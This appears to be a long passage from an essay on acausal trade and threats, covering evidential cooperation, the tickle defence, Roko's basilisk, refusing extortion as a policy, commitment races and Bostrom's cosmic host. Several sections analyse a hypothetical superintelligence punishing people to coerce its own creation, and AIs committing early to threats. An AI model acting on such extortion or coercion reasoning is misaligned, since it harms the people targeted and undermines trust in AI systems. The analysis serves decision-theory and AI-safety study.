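With square-root returns, the gain falls roughly with the square of the credence. Armstrong had noticed this in an earlier model and called it a "double decrease". If an agent thinks the other type is rare, its help is worth less to her, so each side should also give less. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink much less, because the first few units devoted to anyone's values are so valuable that they are worth providing even for agents who are probably uncommon.

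An agent may also doubt that the others reason as she does. Treutlein shows that, in a large enough universe, doubting this about one type of agent has the same effect as thinking that type is rare. Equal doubt about both types makes no difference, because only their relative weights matter. But suppose half of all agents are of the other type, and she thinks they are only a third as likely as her own type to reason like her. The weights are then three to one in favour of her own type, which is equivalent to a credence of one quarter in the other type. With square-root returns, her gain falls from 41 per cent to 5.4 per cent.

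ECL can work even if an agent's decisions correlate only weakly with those of any particular other agent, but the correlation must not be much stronger with agents who share her values than with agents who don't. This is a real concern, because whatever shapes an agent's values may well also shape how she makes decisions. However, people who agree about Newcomb's problem often disagree about ethics, which is some evidence against such a link.

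### Whether the same link can carry hostility

If an agent's kindness is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are kind, the same should hold for malice. Suppose she is tempted to destroy something in her own region only because a distant civilisation would hate to lose it. If she destroys it, she should think it more likely that agents like her are destroying things she would hate to lose. An evidential decision theorist therefore has some reason not to destroy it, and agents like her have the same reason for restraint.

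This can apply even to agents whose values conflict. For example, one civilisation might want as many cathedrals as possible to exist, while another, in a separate universe, wants as few as possible. Each can spend its budget on cathedrals, which the first would build and the second would demolish, or on building hospitals. Spending on cathedrals is worth 1 to the civilisation that does it and −1 to the other. Both value a budget spent on hospitals at v, wherever the hospitals are, and v is between 0 and 1. If both spend on cathedrals, the effects cancel out and each gets 0. If both build hospitals, each gets 2v. A causal decision theorist would spend on cathedrals, since 1 is more than v. An evidential decision theorist would build hospitals if her credence that the other civilisation will match her choice is above 1 / (1 + v). This threshold is two-thirds when v is 0.5 and about 91 per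 cent when v is 0.1. When v is 0, no degree of confidence is enough.

She and a distant opponent that reasons much as she does could therefore cooperate by both holding back, as long as they both value something that the saved resources could be used for. If its values are exactly opposed to hers, restraint gains nothing. If it doesn't reason as she does, her choice is no evidence about what it will do, so its hostility is bad news but gives her no reason for restraint. Her malice would be evidence that it will be kinder only if it were disposed to do the opposite of whatever she does, and it is hard to see how similar reasoning could produce that.

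Cooperation among others can harm an agent even if none of them wants to harm it. In one of Treutlein's games, two players each choose between a private goal, which gives 5 to that player and 5 to a third, and a common goal, which gives 4 to each of the two and nothing to the third. The third player makes 5 for itself in any case. If the first two pursue their private goals, they get 5 each and the third gets 15. If they cooperate, they get 8 each and the third gets 5.

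Refusing to take part in evidential cooperation would not give the third player evidence that the first two will refuse too. It would be refusing because cooperation is bad for its values, and agents who reason in the same way will refuse if cooperation is bad for theirs. The first two players will notice that cooperation is good for their values and continue. The third would therefore prevent nothing by refusing, and would lose whatever it might have gained from its own bargains.

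Threats don't fit this pattern so easily, because one side threatens and the other gives in or refuses. If the victim gives in, that may be evidence that others in her position do too, but giving in doesn't resemble holding back a threat. Her response can bear on what the threatener does if the threatener has predicted it, but reasoning similarly to her isn't enough to give the threatener that prediction.

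As in the telegram puzzle, two similar agents might share a policy that covers both roles, such as threatening when strong and giving in when weak. An agent who adopts it has evidence that others will use it against her values where they are stronger. Suppose four threats out of five succeed and transfer 10 units from the victim to the threatener, while in the fifth the threatener does damage worth 50 to the victim. An agent equally likely to be on either side loses 5 on average for each threat, so she would do better under a shared policy of never threatening. Only an agent who is fairly sure that her values will seldom be on the receiving end has reason to prefer the threatening policy, since she gains 8 on average for each threat she makes.

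Unequal power can also affect a bargain through its starting point. Treutlein describes a game in which two players get 3 each without a deal and could get 4 each by cooperating. The second player also has a destructive option, which would lower its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. If the players measure their gains from this destructive outcome, the Nash bargaining solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first does worse than with no deal. This outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, so evidential reasoning doesn't rule out extortion if agents expect each other to bargain from the worst that each could do. Treating the threat as the starting point assumes that the second player could commit to carrying it out. Treutlein doubts that threats should count in ECL, where nobody actually makes them.

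### Knowing one's own mind

The best-known objection to this use of evidence grew out of a defence of evidential decision theory. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a certain gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Susan would enjoy a cigarette. It seems an evidential decision theorist should tell her to abstain, since smoking would be evidence that she has the gene, and most people think this is bad advice. Ellery Eells and others replied with what is known as the tickle defence: the gene affects her choice only through the desire, which she can already feel. Once she has taken that "tickle" into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes, so she may as well smoke.

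If the argument works for Susan, it may also work against ECL. Suppose an agent believes that 80 per cent of the agents who are inclined to cooperate will do so, against 20 per cent of the rest. She notices that she has this inclination, so her credence that a similar agent will cooperate is now 0.8. Because her evidence is her inclination and not her choice, that credence stays the same whether she cooperates or defects. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, she can expect 1.6 if she cooperates and 2.6 if she defects.

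But the agents who resemble her can also examine their own inclinations. If they have the same inclination and reason as she did, they will also defect, and the figure of 80 per cent was wrong. For her choice to give her no new evidence about theirs, she would already have to know everything her decision has in common with theirs, including how her deliberation will end. Like the two copies of one program, she doesn't know that until she has finished.

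The tickle defence succeeds when the other agents act on their inclinations without reflecting on them, or when the agent herself has effectively already decided. People probably often know which way they are leaning, and by then their final choice may be only weak evidence about anyone else. An agent's choice also can't raise her credence in others' cooperation much if she was already nearly certain of it, for the same reason that she has limited influence over a harm she is nearly certain of.

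### Influence that an agent can use

A woman who gives to charity out of simple kindness has, in a sense, evidence that kind people elsewhere are giving too. But she isn't using that evidence, since she would have given anyway. To use it, she has to think about the link between her choice and theirs and let it affect what she does. Her decision then comes partly from reasoning that most kind people never go through, so it is evidence mainly about those who do. The influence she can use may therefore be much smaller than her total influence.

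Suppose that a million distant agents are as kind as she is, but only a thousand of them consider whether their choices are correlated with anyone else's. If she concludes that she should give more because of the correlation, she learns something about what the thousand will do but little about the others, so she would be wrong to count all million as likely to do the same.

Cooperation may still be worthwhile, because in a very large universe even a tiny fraction of agents may be an enormous number, and the percentage gains in Treutlein's model depend on proportions. But the values she should give weight to are those of agents who reason about correlated choices, and these agents may be an unusual minority. If they mostly share her values, she has few agents to trade with. If most of them are, say, artificial minds with strange aims, she may have many partners but little idea what they want.

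### When neither side can check

Defenders of bargains between universes sometimes compare them to ordinary acts of trust, such as leaving money in an unattended box at a farm gate or donating to a charity in a country one will never visit. They argue that every trade involves some risk that the other party won't deliver, so a trade with another universe is just an unusually risky one.

The comparison omits that the farmer will open the box that evening and will stop putting out eggs if it is empty too often. The buyer therefore has an ordinary reason to pay, which is that paying helps keep the stall open. Even where one side can never check, the other usually can, and that is enough for one party's conduct to affect the other's. Between separate universes neither side can check, so breaking the bargain here would not cause the distant agent to act differently. A causal decision theorist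 who trusts the farmer completely still has a reason to pay, while one who trusts the distant agent completely has no reason to keep the bargain, so greater uncertainty does not explain the difference between the cases.

An evidential decision theorist can accept all this. In ECL, if the distant agent cooperates, it does so because it reached the same conclusion from similar reasoning, not to reward her, so it doesn't need to find out what she did. The argument for cooperating depends entirely on whether her choice is evidence about the other agent's and whether such evidence is a reason to act, so comparisons with everyday trust add nothing to it. The objection is much more damaging to bargains in which each side performs only if the other does. Neither side can see whether the other has performed, so each must rely on a prediction accurate enough to distinguish a partner who will keep the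 bargain from one who only intends to look as if she will.

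## Threats from powers that cannot be met, and the case for refusing them

A racketeer tells a baker that he will burn down her bakery unless she pays him £100 a week. For his threat to work, he has to control something she values, and the harm has to depend on what she does, because she would gain nothing by paying if he meant to burn the bakery anyway. He also needs a way to find out whether she has paid, and she has to know what he wants. Finally, he needs a reason to burn the bakery if she refuses, or she has to think he has one, because he can't collect money from a bakery he has burned down.

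An acausal threat is a conditional plan to do harm, made by an agent that cannot send its demand or observe the response. A power in another universe can make only this kind of threat.

| What a threat needs | The racketeer | A power in another universe |
|---|---|---|
| Control of something the target values | He can reach the bakery | It has this only if she cares what happens in its region, or might be a copy living there |
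| Harm that depends on her act | He waits to see whether she pays | It has to act on a forecast of what she will do |
| A way to learn what she did | He counts the money | It has only the same forecast |
| A target who knows the demand | He tells her | She has to work out what it wants |
| A reason to carry the threat out | Other shopkeepers are watching | It must have bound itself in advance, in a way she can work out |

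### What contact does for a threat

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why the last of these conditions is hard to meet even for people who can talk to each other. He distinguished threats that only describe one's incentives, such as a threat to fight if attacked, from threats to do something one would have no reason to do when the time came, such as ramming a car that doesn't give way. Someone who makes the second kind of threat gains from making it but not from carrying it out, so he has a reason to bind himself beforehand but none to act once the threat has failed.

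People can bind themselves in many ways, such as burning the bridge behind them in battle, but this influences the other side only if the other side can see it. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so a seller who sees the bet knows that the buyer will pay no more than $16,000. If the buyer kept the bet secret, he would lose the freedom to pay $17,000 and get nothing in return.

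The target of a threat also has to be able to recognise the punishment. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling thought the announcement lacked credibility because the agency had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told a penalty from an ordinary allowance. The problem is much worse for a distant power, because nobody here will ever see what it does. It also can't build a reputation with its target by carrying out a few small threats first.

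Lack of contact can also protect a target. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family, and Schelling tentatively suggests a law that would confine the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. *The Art of Commitment* compares threatening a statesman who may not understand to threatening a puppy. If the target can't hear or understand, Schelling writes, "the threat cannot work and you very likely will not even make it".

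However, the target has to be out of reach before the threatener commits to the threat. Schelling warns that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender can no longer withdraw the threat. Disconnected agents have no messengers and may not share a calendar, so "before" can't simply mean "at an earlier date". Instead, the power must take a correct forecast of the target's response into account when it decides whether to commit.

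The power and its target therefore have to model each other, since they cannot exchange messages, observe each other or make visible commitments. The target must work out that the power exists, what it wants and whether it will carry out the harm. The power must work out that she exists, what she values and whether she will give in. Each must also predict what the other will predict. Even if both succeed, a target who follows causal decision theory, has separable values and is sure where she is will ignore the threat, because giving in would not prevent any of the harm.

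### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of such a threat comes from LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. In July 2010, a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could one day exist but had not helped to create it. It would do this so that people in 2010 would help in order to avoid the punishment. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look, because only people who had thought about the superintelligence would be at risk. According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, Roko intended it as an argument against building such an AI.

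Yudkowsky, one of the forum's founders, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want others to become obsessed with it. He also worried that some version of the argument might work, though he didn't think this one did. The ban drew much more attention to the idea than it had received before.

The superintelligence in Roko's basilisk would exist only after its targets had acted, so it could not change what they did. But it could read records of their actions and might punish any targets who were still alive. It therefore meets more of the conditions for a threat than a fully disconnected power, such as one in another universe, which would have no such records.

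Some people still find the idea frightening. Raemon writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month the forum's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about threats of this kind. Other users explain why the threats don't work, and the newcomer replies with a case the explanation didn't cover. Raemon's impression is that no explanation satisfies these people for long, because looking for reassurance feeds the anxiety that prompts it. He recommends sleep, exercise, and one or two long conversations with a friend who agrees to take the worry seriously. He guesses that more than 30 per cent of those who stay anxious for over a month have symptoms that call for medical help. He has never watched anyone recover, so he says he doesn't know what works. He also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and live quite calmly.

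Someone's anxiety has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. But most of the reasons to think it unsound apply to distant powers in general.

### Refusing as a policy

Suppose a power would gain 10 units if its target gave in, and would lose 5 by harming her if she refused. If y is the probability that she gives in, the power expects to gain 10y − 5(1 − y) by threatening her, which is positive only if y is above one third. If it knows that she always refuses, it expects to lose 5, so it has no reason to threaten her.

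People use this defence in ordinary life. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and locks, and police officers whose traffic tickets are numbered and can't be erased. Once an officer has written down the licence number, the motorist gains nothing by threatening him. An updateless agent doesn't need such a device, because she will refuse whenever refusing was the best policy to have.

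A distant power can't see its target announce that she will refuse, so it has to predict that she would. This seems to leave it with a dilemma. If it can predict her response accurately, it can see that threatening her is pointless. If it can't, the harm it does won't depend on what she does, so she would gain nothing by giving in.

The power might escape the dilemma if it knew how people like her respond on average. Suppose it knows that 36 per cent of them would give in, but not which ones. Threatening them all is worth 0.4 units per target, so it may go ahead, and it can do harm in proportion to the number it expects to refuse. One person's refusal will not then protect her. Under evidential decision theory, her refusal can still be good news if enough of the others reason as she does. If it indicates that only 30 per cent will give in, threatening them is worth −0.5 units per target,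 and she can expect the power not to make the threat. But if it indicates a fall only to 35 per cent, the threat is still worth making, and she should expect slightly more harm.

Refusing can also lead to large losses when threateners make mistakes. Suppose the target loses 10 if she gives in and 1,000 if the harm is done. If half of the powers that might threaten her would do so on learning that she gives in, she loses an average of 5 per power by giving in. If she is known to refuse, and a proportion m of the powers threaten her anyway and do the harm, she loses an average of 1,000m per power. Refusing is then better only if m is below 0.005. However, a power that knows she gives in has no reason to demand only 10 when it could demand almost 1,000. If each power demanded that much, she would lose an average of nearly 500 by giving in, and refusing would be better as long as m was below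 about one half.

A refuser also has to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. Suppose a civilisation would preserve some languages she values in return for music. If she offers no music, it is declining to trade if it lets those languages die out, but carrying out a threat if it destroys languages it would otherwise have left alone. The difference depends on what it would have done if it hadn't hoped to influence anyone, and she can't observe that. If she is too suspicious, she will turn down good bargains.

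### What the threatener gains by carrying it out

In a 2014 statement that Raemon quotes, Yudkowsky says the most obvious problem with Roko's basilisk is that punishing people would use up resources and gain the superintelligence nothing. By the time it exists, its targets will already have helped or not helped, so a causal decision theorist in its position would leave them alone.

Yudkowsky doesn't consider this decisive. Many people doubt that rational agents must always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and most of their reasons would also allow a rational agent to carry out a threat. It might do so because others give in to the kind of agent that carries out threats.

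But the power would do even better by bluffing, like the distant superintelligence in Arbital's article. It has a reason to be sincere only if its targets can tell a sincere threatener from a bluffer. Yudkowsky compares this to cooperation between two programs that know a great deal about each other and are both trying hard to cooperate. He thinks nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to become a suitable target for this kind of blackmail, even on purpose.

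One reader of Raemon's essay asked why the superintelligence would need such knowledgeable targets, when punishing people might be worthwhile if it made cooperation even slightly more likely. The arithmetic supports this. If a power gains a million units from compliance and loses one unit by punishing a refusal, meaning its threat is worthwhile if doing so raises the probability of compliance by more than about one in a million. But the increase has to come from meaning the threat, not from seeming to mean it. Someone who learns of the basilisk from a web page will be equally frightened whether or not the eventual superintelligence punishes people, because the page would be the same either way. The increase for that person is therefore zero or very close to it, so even enormous stakes give the power no reason to punish.

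This reply becomes weaker as the target's knowledge improves, since a bluff wouldn't fool someone who could examine the power's decision procedure.

A power might also carry out threats to impress its own neighbours, who can see what it does. It would then do the harm regardless of what a target in another universe decided.

### Whether people could be targets

Raemon thinks that making a specific conditional deal with a superintelligence would require simulating it in great detail, and he would want a brain at least the size of a planet before trying. A person who vaguely imagines a possible AI is not simulating it in that detail, so she would not know how it would respond to her choices, even if it knew exactly what she would do.

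Powers that are not superintelligent would be much easier for a person to model. An alien with an ordinary mind, for example, might control enough computing power to predict people here. But the person has no evidence about which aliens exist or what they want, and she would have to model a particular alien modelling her. She can imagine almost unlimited demands, and some of them are opposites that may cancel out.

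The mathematician Andrew Critch, whose argument Raemon also quotes, thinks agents could use proofs instead of simulating each other, which would take much less computation. Suppose each member of a group cooperates if they can prove this statement: "If there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates." A short theorem called Payor's lemma implies that they all cooperate. This avoids an endless chain of agents modelling each other's models of them.

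If Critch is right, an agent may need much less than a planet-sized brain to deal with a distant power. She would still need to know what rule it follows, and she cannot work out an unknown agent's rule by logic alone. If she merely supposes that it follows a threatening rule, she can prove only what follows from that supposition.

Another reader of Raemon's essay pointed out that this reassurance applies only to people. Advanced AIs, whether or not they share human values, might be able to model distant powers well enough to be worth threatening, and they might control most of what people care about. The argument from ignorance does not apply in that case.

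Ignorance also protects a target only if the threatener knows about it. Schelling thinks genuine ignorance may be the best defence because it is more convincing than pretended ignorance. But if the threatener isn't convinced and commits himself to the threat anyway, both sides lose. A distant power that overestimated how well people understood it could do harm without influencing anyone.

### Too many possible targets

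The distant power is ignorant too, since it can't observe anyone here. It has to infer from general principles what kinds of creature exist and how they would respond. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. An agent with N bits of uncertainty is as unsure as if it faced 2^N equally likely possibilities. If the power divides its effort evenly among them, each possible target gets 1/2^N of the effort, which is about a thousandth for ten bits and about a millionth for twenty.

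A power that knew everything about Earth except which of its eight billion people it was dealing with would still need about 33 bits of information to identify that person. Predicting the order of one shuffled pack of cards takes about 226 bits, and the history that produced a particular person contains many accidents of that kind. The power can easily invent people who might exist, but it would be extraordinarily lucky to hit on one who does. According to the entropy argument, nobody on Earth should therefore expect a distant power to devote much effort to them in particular.

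The argument is much weaker against a threat to a whole class of agents, such as a plan to do harm in proportion to the number of civilisations that build a certain type of machine. The power making this threat would need to predict how common such civilisations are, but not details like the order of anyone's playing cards. The number of bits it needs depends only on the details that affect how its targets respond, and there may be few such details. But each civilisation's choice would then matter only as evidence about the others.

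Threatening many agents may also take fewer resources than making them offers. An agent that promises rewards has to give them to everyone who accepts, whereas Schelling points out that a threat doesn't have to be carried out if it succeeds. The power still has to model its possible targets and punish those who refuse, but it would use few resources if nearly all of them gave in.

A more difficult objection is that the power could fill its region with invented people who can't tell they are invented, instead of finding real ones. Someone on Earth doesn't know how typical her world's accidents are either, so she may not be able to rule out that she is invented. Defenders of the entropy argument answer that worlds arising directly from simple physical laws deserve far more credence than any particular world that somebody invents inside one of them. Whether they are right depends on what prior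 credences an agent should have, which counting bits alone can't settle.

### Norms among many civilisations

Critch also thinks that if distant agents can influence each other at all, there are probably a vast number of them, so people who worry about a single hostile power are imagining the wrong situation. A civilisation would do better to work out what nearly all of these agents would value, since many might reward it at once. Guessing what one of them wants and trying to satisfy it would gain little. The agents could also converge on norms, including norms against certain kinds of trade, by each working out what others reasoning about the same question would accept. Critch calls the result "acausal normalcy", and he thinks human moral philosophers have long been attempting something roughly like it.

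He expects these norms to include respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side, so extortion violates such a norm. Many civilisations might also reject extortion for economic reasons, because carrying out a threat destroys things that somebody values, and most civilisations would prefer that nobody did this. On this view, a civilisation that practised extortion would lose its bargains with all the others.

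Raemon likens humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have laws and obligations to each other. Critch's view did not reassure one anxious reader of Raemon's essay, who found it a bit scarier that agents might only need to reason about what others would do, without simulating them.

The main weakness in Critch's argument is enforcement. In ordinary life, people have to identify an extorter before they can boycott it. Civilisations in separate universes cannot observe each other, so each would have to predict which of the others practise extortion, modelling them about as accurately as a threatener has to model its victims. Norms may restrain extortion if civilisations can do this, but if they cannot, acausal threats may not work either and norms are hardly needed. The danger is greatest if a power can predict its victims well but others cannot predict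 it.

The norms could also turn out badly. Most advanced civilisations might consist of AIs with strange aims, and these AIs might merge their values through some kind of bargain without caring about anyone's boundaries. A power with unusual aims may have little to gain from trade and so little to lose from a boycott. Critch doesn't claim that such norms work like laws of physics. He notes that people often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the norms.

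### Commitment races

Refusing threats works best when the threatener predicts the refusal before committing to the threat. But a threatener would like its targets to predict its commitment before they commit to refusing. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can lead agents to race to commit before they have thought enough.

He says that agents who consider only the expected consequences of their acts are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has already committed to a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to swerve.

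Here is a numerical version. Two powers in separate universes each control things that the other values, and each may concede or stand firm. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the row player:

| | Other concedes | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Stand firm | 8, 2 | −50, −50 |

Suppose each agent can bind itself to stand firm now, while it knows nothing about the other, or wait until it has worked out what the other has done. If only one binds itself, the other concedes, because 2 is better than −50. If both wait, they settle on 5 each. Let p be the probability that the other binds itself at once. Binding is then worth 8(1 − p) − 50p and waiting is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p, so binding is better if p is below 3/55, or about 5.5 per cent.

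If each puts the probability at 2 per cent, each expects 6.84 from binding itself and 4.94 from waiting. So both bind themselves, and each gets −50.

Each would be more careful if it knew that the other was making the same calculation. In one equilibrium, each binds itself with probability 3/55, and disaster occurs in about 0.3 per cent of cases. A milder disaster would leave them worse off on average, because each would bind itself more often. If each lost 5 instead of 50 when both stood firm, each would bind itself 30 per cent of the time, both would do so in 9 per cent of cases, and each could expect about 4.1 instead of 4.8.

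If the two reason alike, evidential decision theory favours waiting. Suppose an agent has credence m that the other will make the same choice. Binding herself is worth 8(1 − m) − 50m and waiting is worth 5m + 2(1 − m), so she should wait if m is above about 10 per cent. Kokotajlo's agents are at risk mainly when they think others are unlikely to make the same choice, or when they commit themselves before noticing that the others reason as they do.

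Schelling had described a similar predicament, in which two people bargain by post. Each is bound by his offer as soon as he signs it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. If they sign incompatible offers, there is no deal. Schelling observes that someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, since the other side's commitment can't deter him from making his own. When neither can receive letters, as with two powers in separate universes, both have this reason to sign, though fear of a deadlock may still restrain them.

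In Kokotajlo's account, agents gradually learn about each other while making choices, and an agent is "first" if it commits itself before learning of the others' commitments, largely regardless of who acts earlier in time. Committing early therefore means committing while knowing very little. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

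The danger remains even if both sides mean well. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3. If each has bound itself to the rule that favours it, A demands 66.7 and B demands 50, which adds up to 116.7 units out of 100, and each thinks the other is the bully.

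### Whether clever agents could avoid the race

Some people think superintelligent agents could solve this problem easily. They argue that an agent loses the chance to commit first only when it works out what the other has committed to, so it can think about what would be fair for as long as it likes, provided it avoids working that out. They also think simple, stubborn agents that commit at once have little power unless somebody cleverer built them to be stubborn, in which case the others can deal with the builder.

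Clever agents could also make their penalties proportionate. Suppose each side secretly demands a share of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves. It then destroys another half a unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with x per cent, where x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x = 47. Their small disagreement destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of starting a war.

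The further penalty keeps either side from being greedy. Without it, someone who demanded 70 per cent would get all of it from a meek opponent and would still get 49 from one who demanded 51. The penalty reduces that 49 to 28.

These rules help much less when the sides disagree by a lot. If both demand 60 per cent, each ends up with 20. If A and B apply the rules to their dispute over 100 units, A gets about 33.3 and B about 16.7, so they destroy half of what they were dividing because they used different textbook definitions of fairness. Agents also have to agree on the rules, or at least choose compatible ones, and they can't negotiate about that either.

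An agent may also be unable to think hard about what demand is fair without learning what the other side has committed to. To decide what the other side would consider fair, it has to imagine how the other side reasons, and a superintelligence that imagines this well enough may discover the other's commitment by accident. It could commit in advance to ignoring anything it discovers this way, but it would be making that commitment early in its deliberations, when it may not yet understand which discoveries it should ignore.

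## Whether evidence can remove the uncertainty

If a distant power matters to an agent only because she is uncertain, she might hope that learning more would let her disregard it. She may be unsure whether the power exists, what it wants, whether she is inside a domain it controls, or how it would respond to her choice. No signal will ever reach her to answer these questions, but people often learn about things they can't observe by studying things they can, as with the spaceship that has flown over the horizon. This works much better for some of the four questions than for others.

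### What could count as evidence

Cosmology bears on whether distant powers exist. Bostrom points out that space is infinite if it is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and doesn't loop back on itself. He infers that it would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. Astronomers can measure the curvature of the part of space they can see, but no measurement is exact enough to prove that space is perfectly flat. Still, a closed universe that looks flat from here would have to be very large, so it would probably contain other civilisations.

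Evidence for separate universes has to come from testing a theory that predicts them. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict a vast number of universes, and physicists can test such a theory by checking its predictions about our own. If a rival theory made the same predictions about our universe without predicting any others, no observation could favour either theory.

There is much less evidence about what distant civilisations want, because people have observed only one civilisation. Suppose an agent starts by treating every possible proportion of civilisations that practise extortion as equally likely. Learning that her own civilisation practises it raises her credence that any other given one does from one half to two-thirds. Even that update assumes that hers is a random sample, but the civilisations she worries about may be billions of years older, and nobody has observed one that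 old. Some writers expect old civilisations to be expansionist, since one splinter group can start a wave of colonisation even if everyone else opposes it. Others expect them to blend into their surroundings, or to lie dormant until the universe is cold enough for computing to use little energy.

An agent who wants to know how a power would respond to her needs to know what it would do under each of her options. Even with a neighbour, she sees only the response to the option she takes. She could run experiments on people or programs here, such as putting pairs of similar reasoners in separate rooms and counting how often their choices match. The results would be some evidence of how closely similar reasoners' choices correlate in general, but she would have to assume that the results extend to aliens. They would also tell her little about a power that acts on a forecast of her, because nobody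 here can forecast people that well.

### A perfect simulation

Bayes's theorem explains why evidence is least helpful on the question of where she is. Let S be the hypothesis that she lives in a simulation, N the hypothesis that she doesn't, and E everything she has observed. In its odds form, the theorem is

P(S | E) / P(N | E) = [P(S) / P(N)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | N)].

Her odds after seeing the evidence are her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis made the evidence.

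Suppose her prior credence in S is 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4, and she thinks half of all simulators would have revealed themselves by now, but none has. That silence is certain if she is not in a simulation and has a probability of one half if she is, so the odds fall to 1 to 8 and her credence in S to about 0.11. Looking for glitches works the same way.

But a perfect simulation would give her exactly the experiences she would have had outside it. P(E | S) and P(E | N) are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay where her prior put them, however many observations she collects. The argument from silence also fails against a simulator who never intervenes, and Bostrom mentions that the purpose of a simulation might require its maker not to interfere. As she keeps finding no glitches or messages, she can rule out careless simulators and those who send messages, and her remaining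 credence in S goes to the simulators she could never detect.

The likelihood ratio is guaranteed to be 1 only when she compares a copy with its original in the same world, so she can still learn about how many copies there are. Suppose she gives equal credence to two possible worlds. In the first, computing is cheap and someone runs nine perfect copies of each person. In the second, computing is expensive and there are no copies. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the ten people in her state in the first world, and doesn't favour that world for containing more people (as the self-indication assumption would), her credence that she is a copy is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Engineers then discover that computing is cheap. This rules out the world with no copies, so her credence rises to 0.9, even though an original and a copy would both have read about the discovery.

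In an example of Bostrom's, a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator comes into existence, and if one does, it runs vast numbers of simulations. If the toss has a single outcome, an agent who rejects the self-indication assumption should be about 50 per cent confident that she is in a simulation. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes happen in different branches, so nearly everyone with her experiences is in a simulation and she should be almost certain that she is too. Evidence for many-worlds should therefore make her much more confident that she is in a simulation, but it would be hard to get because the main interpretations make nearly the same predictions.

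### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* is the fullest attempt to argue from evidence of this kind to conclusions about how to act. He uses "cosmic host" to mean an entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which might be civilisations that span galaxies, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in several ways: the universe may be immense or infinite, there may be many universes, we may live in a simulation, a religion may be true, or humans may later build a superintelligence powerful enough to qualify. His argument does not rely on aliens in the observable universe, which he thinks is arguably unlikely to contain any.

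The definition of a host is so broad that its existence is fairly easy to support, but evidence that one exists is little help in working out what it is like. Bostrom allows for anything from a host whose members fight each other to one that is fully unified. A large universe makes both generous and cruel powers more likely to exist somewhere.

Some regions may be beyond the host's physical reach, but Bostrom says it could still influence them. It could model how people there act and make what it does in its own regions depend on those models. This would work only if those people care about the host's regions and take the dependence into account. He also describes an indirect motive, in which one member of the host, A, wants people here to behave in a certain way only because another member, B, models them and will treat A better or worse depending on what it expects them to do. A could then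 have preferences about human conduct without caring about humans. This motive adds to the possible reasons for distant powers to take an interest in us, but it requires B to model us well and A to model B.

In his other examples, the disconnection is only temporary because contact eventually happens. A more advanced civilisation may arrive, or people who were once out of reach may build a superintelligence that joins the host.

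Bostrom thinks we would have both moral and prudential reasons to respect any norms the host has. In discussing whether to leave such decisions to our successors, he says that some of the prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty. Better-informed successors should be better at seeing any robust prudential reasons. But he compares our present position to being behind a veil of ignorance. People who don't know what place they will have in a society have selfish reasons to choose fair rules for it, and may lose those reasons if they learn they are rich. Similarly, our successors might learn that they have nothing to gain from respecting the host. If the host foresees this, it may care what we decide now, especially whether we produce successors who would respect its norms for moral reasons.

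### A ladder of assumptions

A critique published in 2026 arranges Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder, in which each rung depends on those below it:

1. Some form of rationality is a useful basis for thinking about aliens and superintelligences.
2. At least some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without contact.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
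4. Some of these preferences are morally binding on us, or give us prudential reasons.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each rung has a probability of 0.8 given the ones below it, the whole ladder has a probability of about 0.33. If that probability is 0.5 instead, the ladder's is about 0.03.

The critique raises doubts about every step of the argument. Animals get by on rules of thumb suited to their surroundings, and alien minds may be very effective in theirs without reasoning in any way we would recognise. If a strong civilisation can impose a rule on everyone else while giving up almost nothing, the rule is domination rather than a norm, which weakens any moral reason to follow it. Civilisations that differ radically may model each other so badly that their choices hardly correlate. The critique also suggests that reasoning and simulation may never settle whether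 a host exists, so even a superintelligence might need evidence from astronomy.

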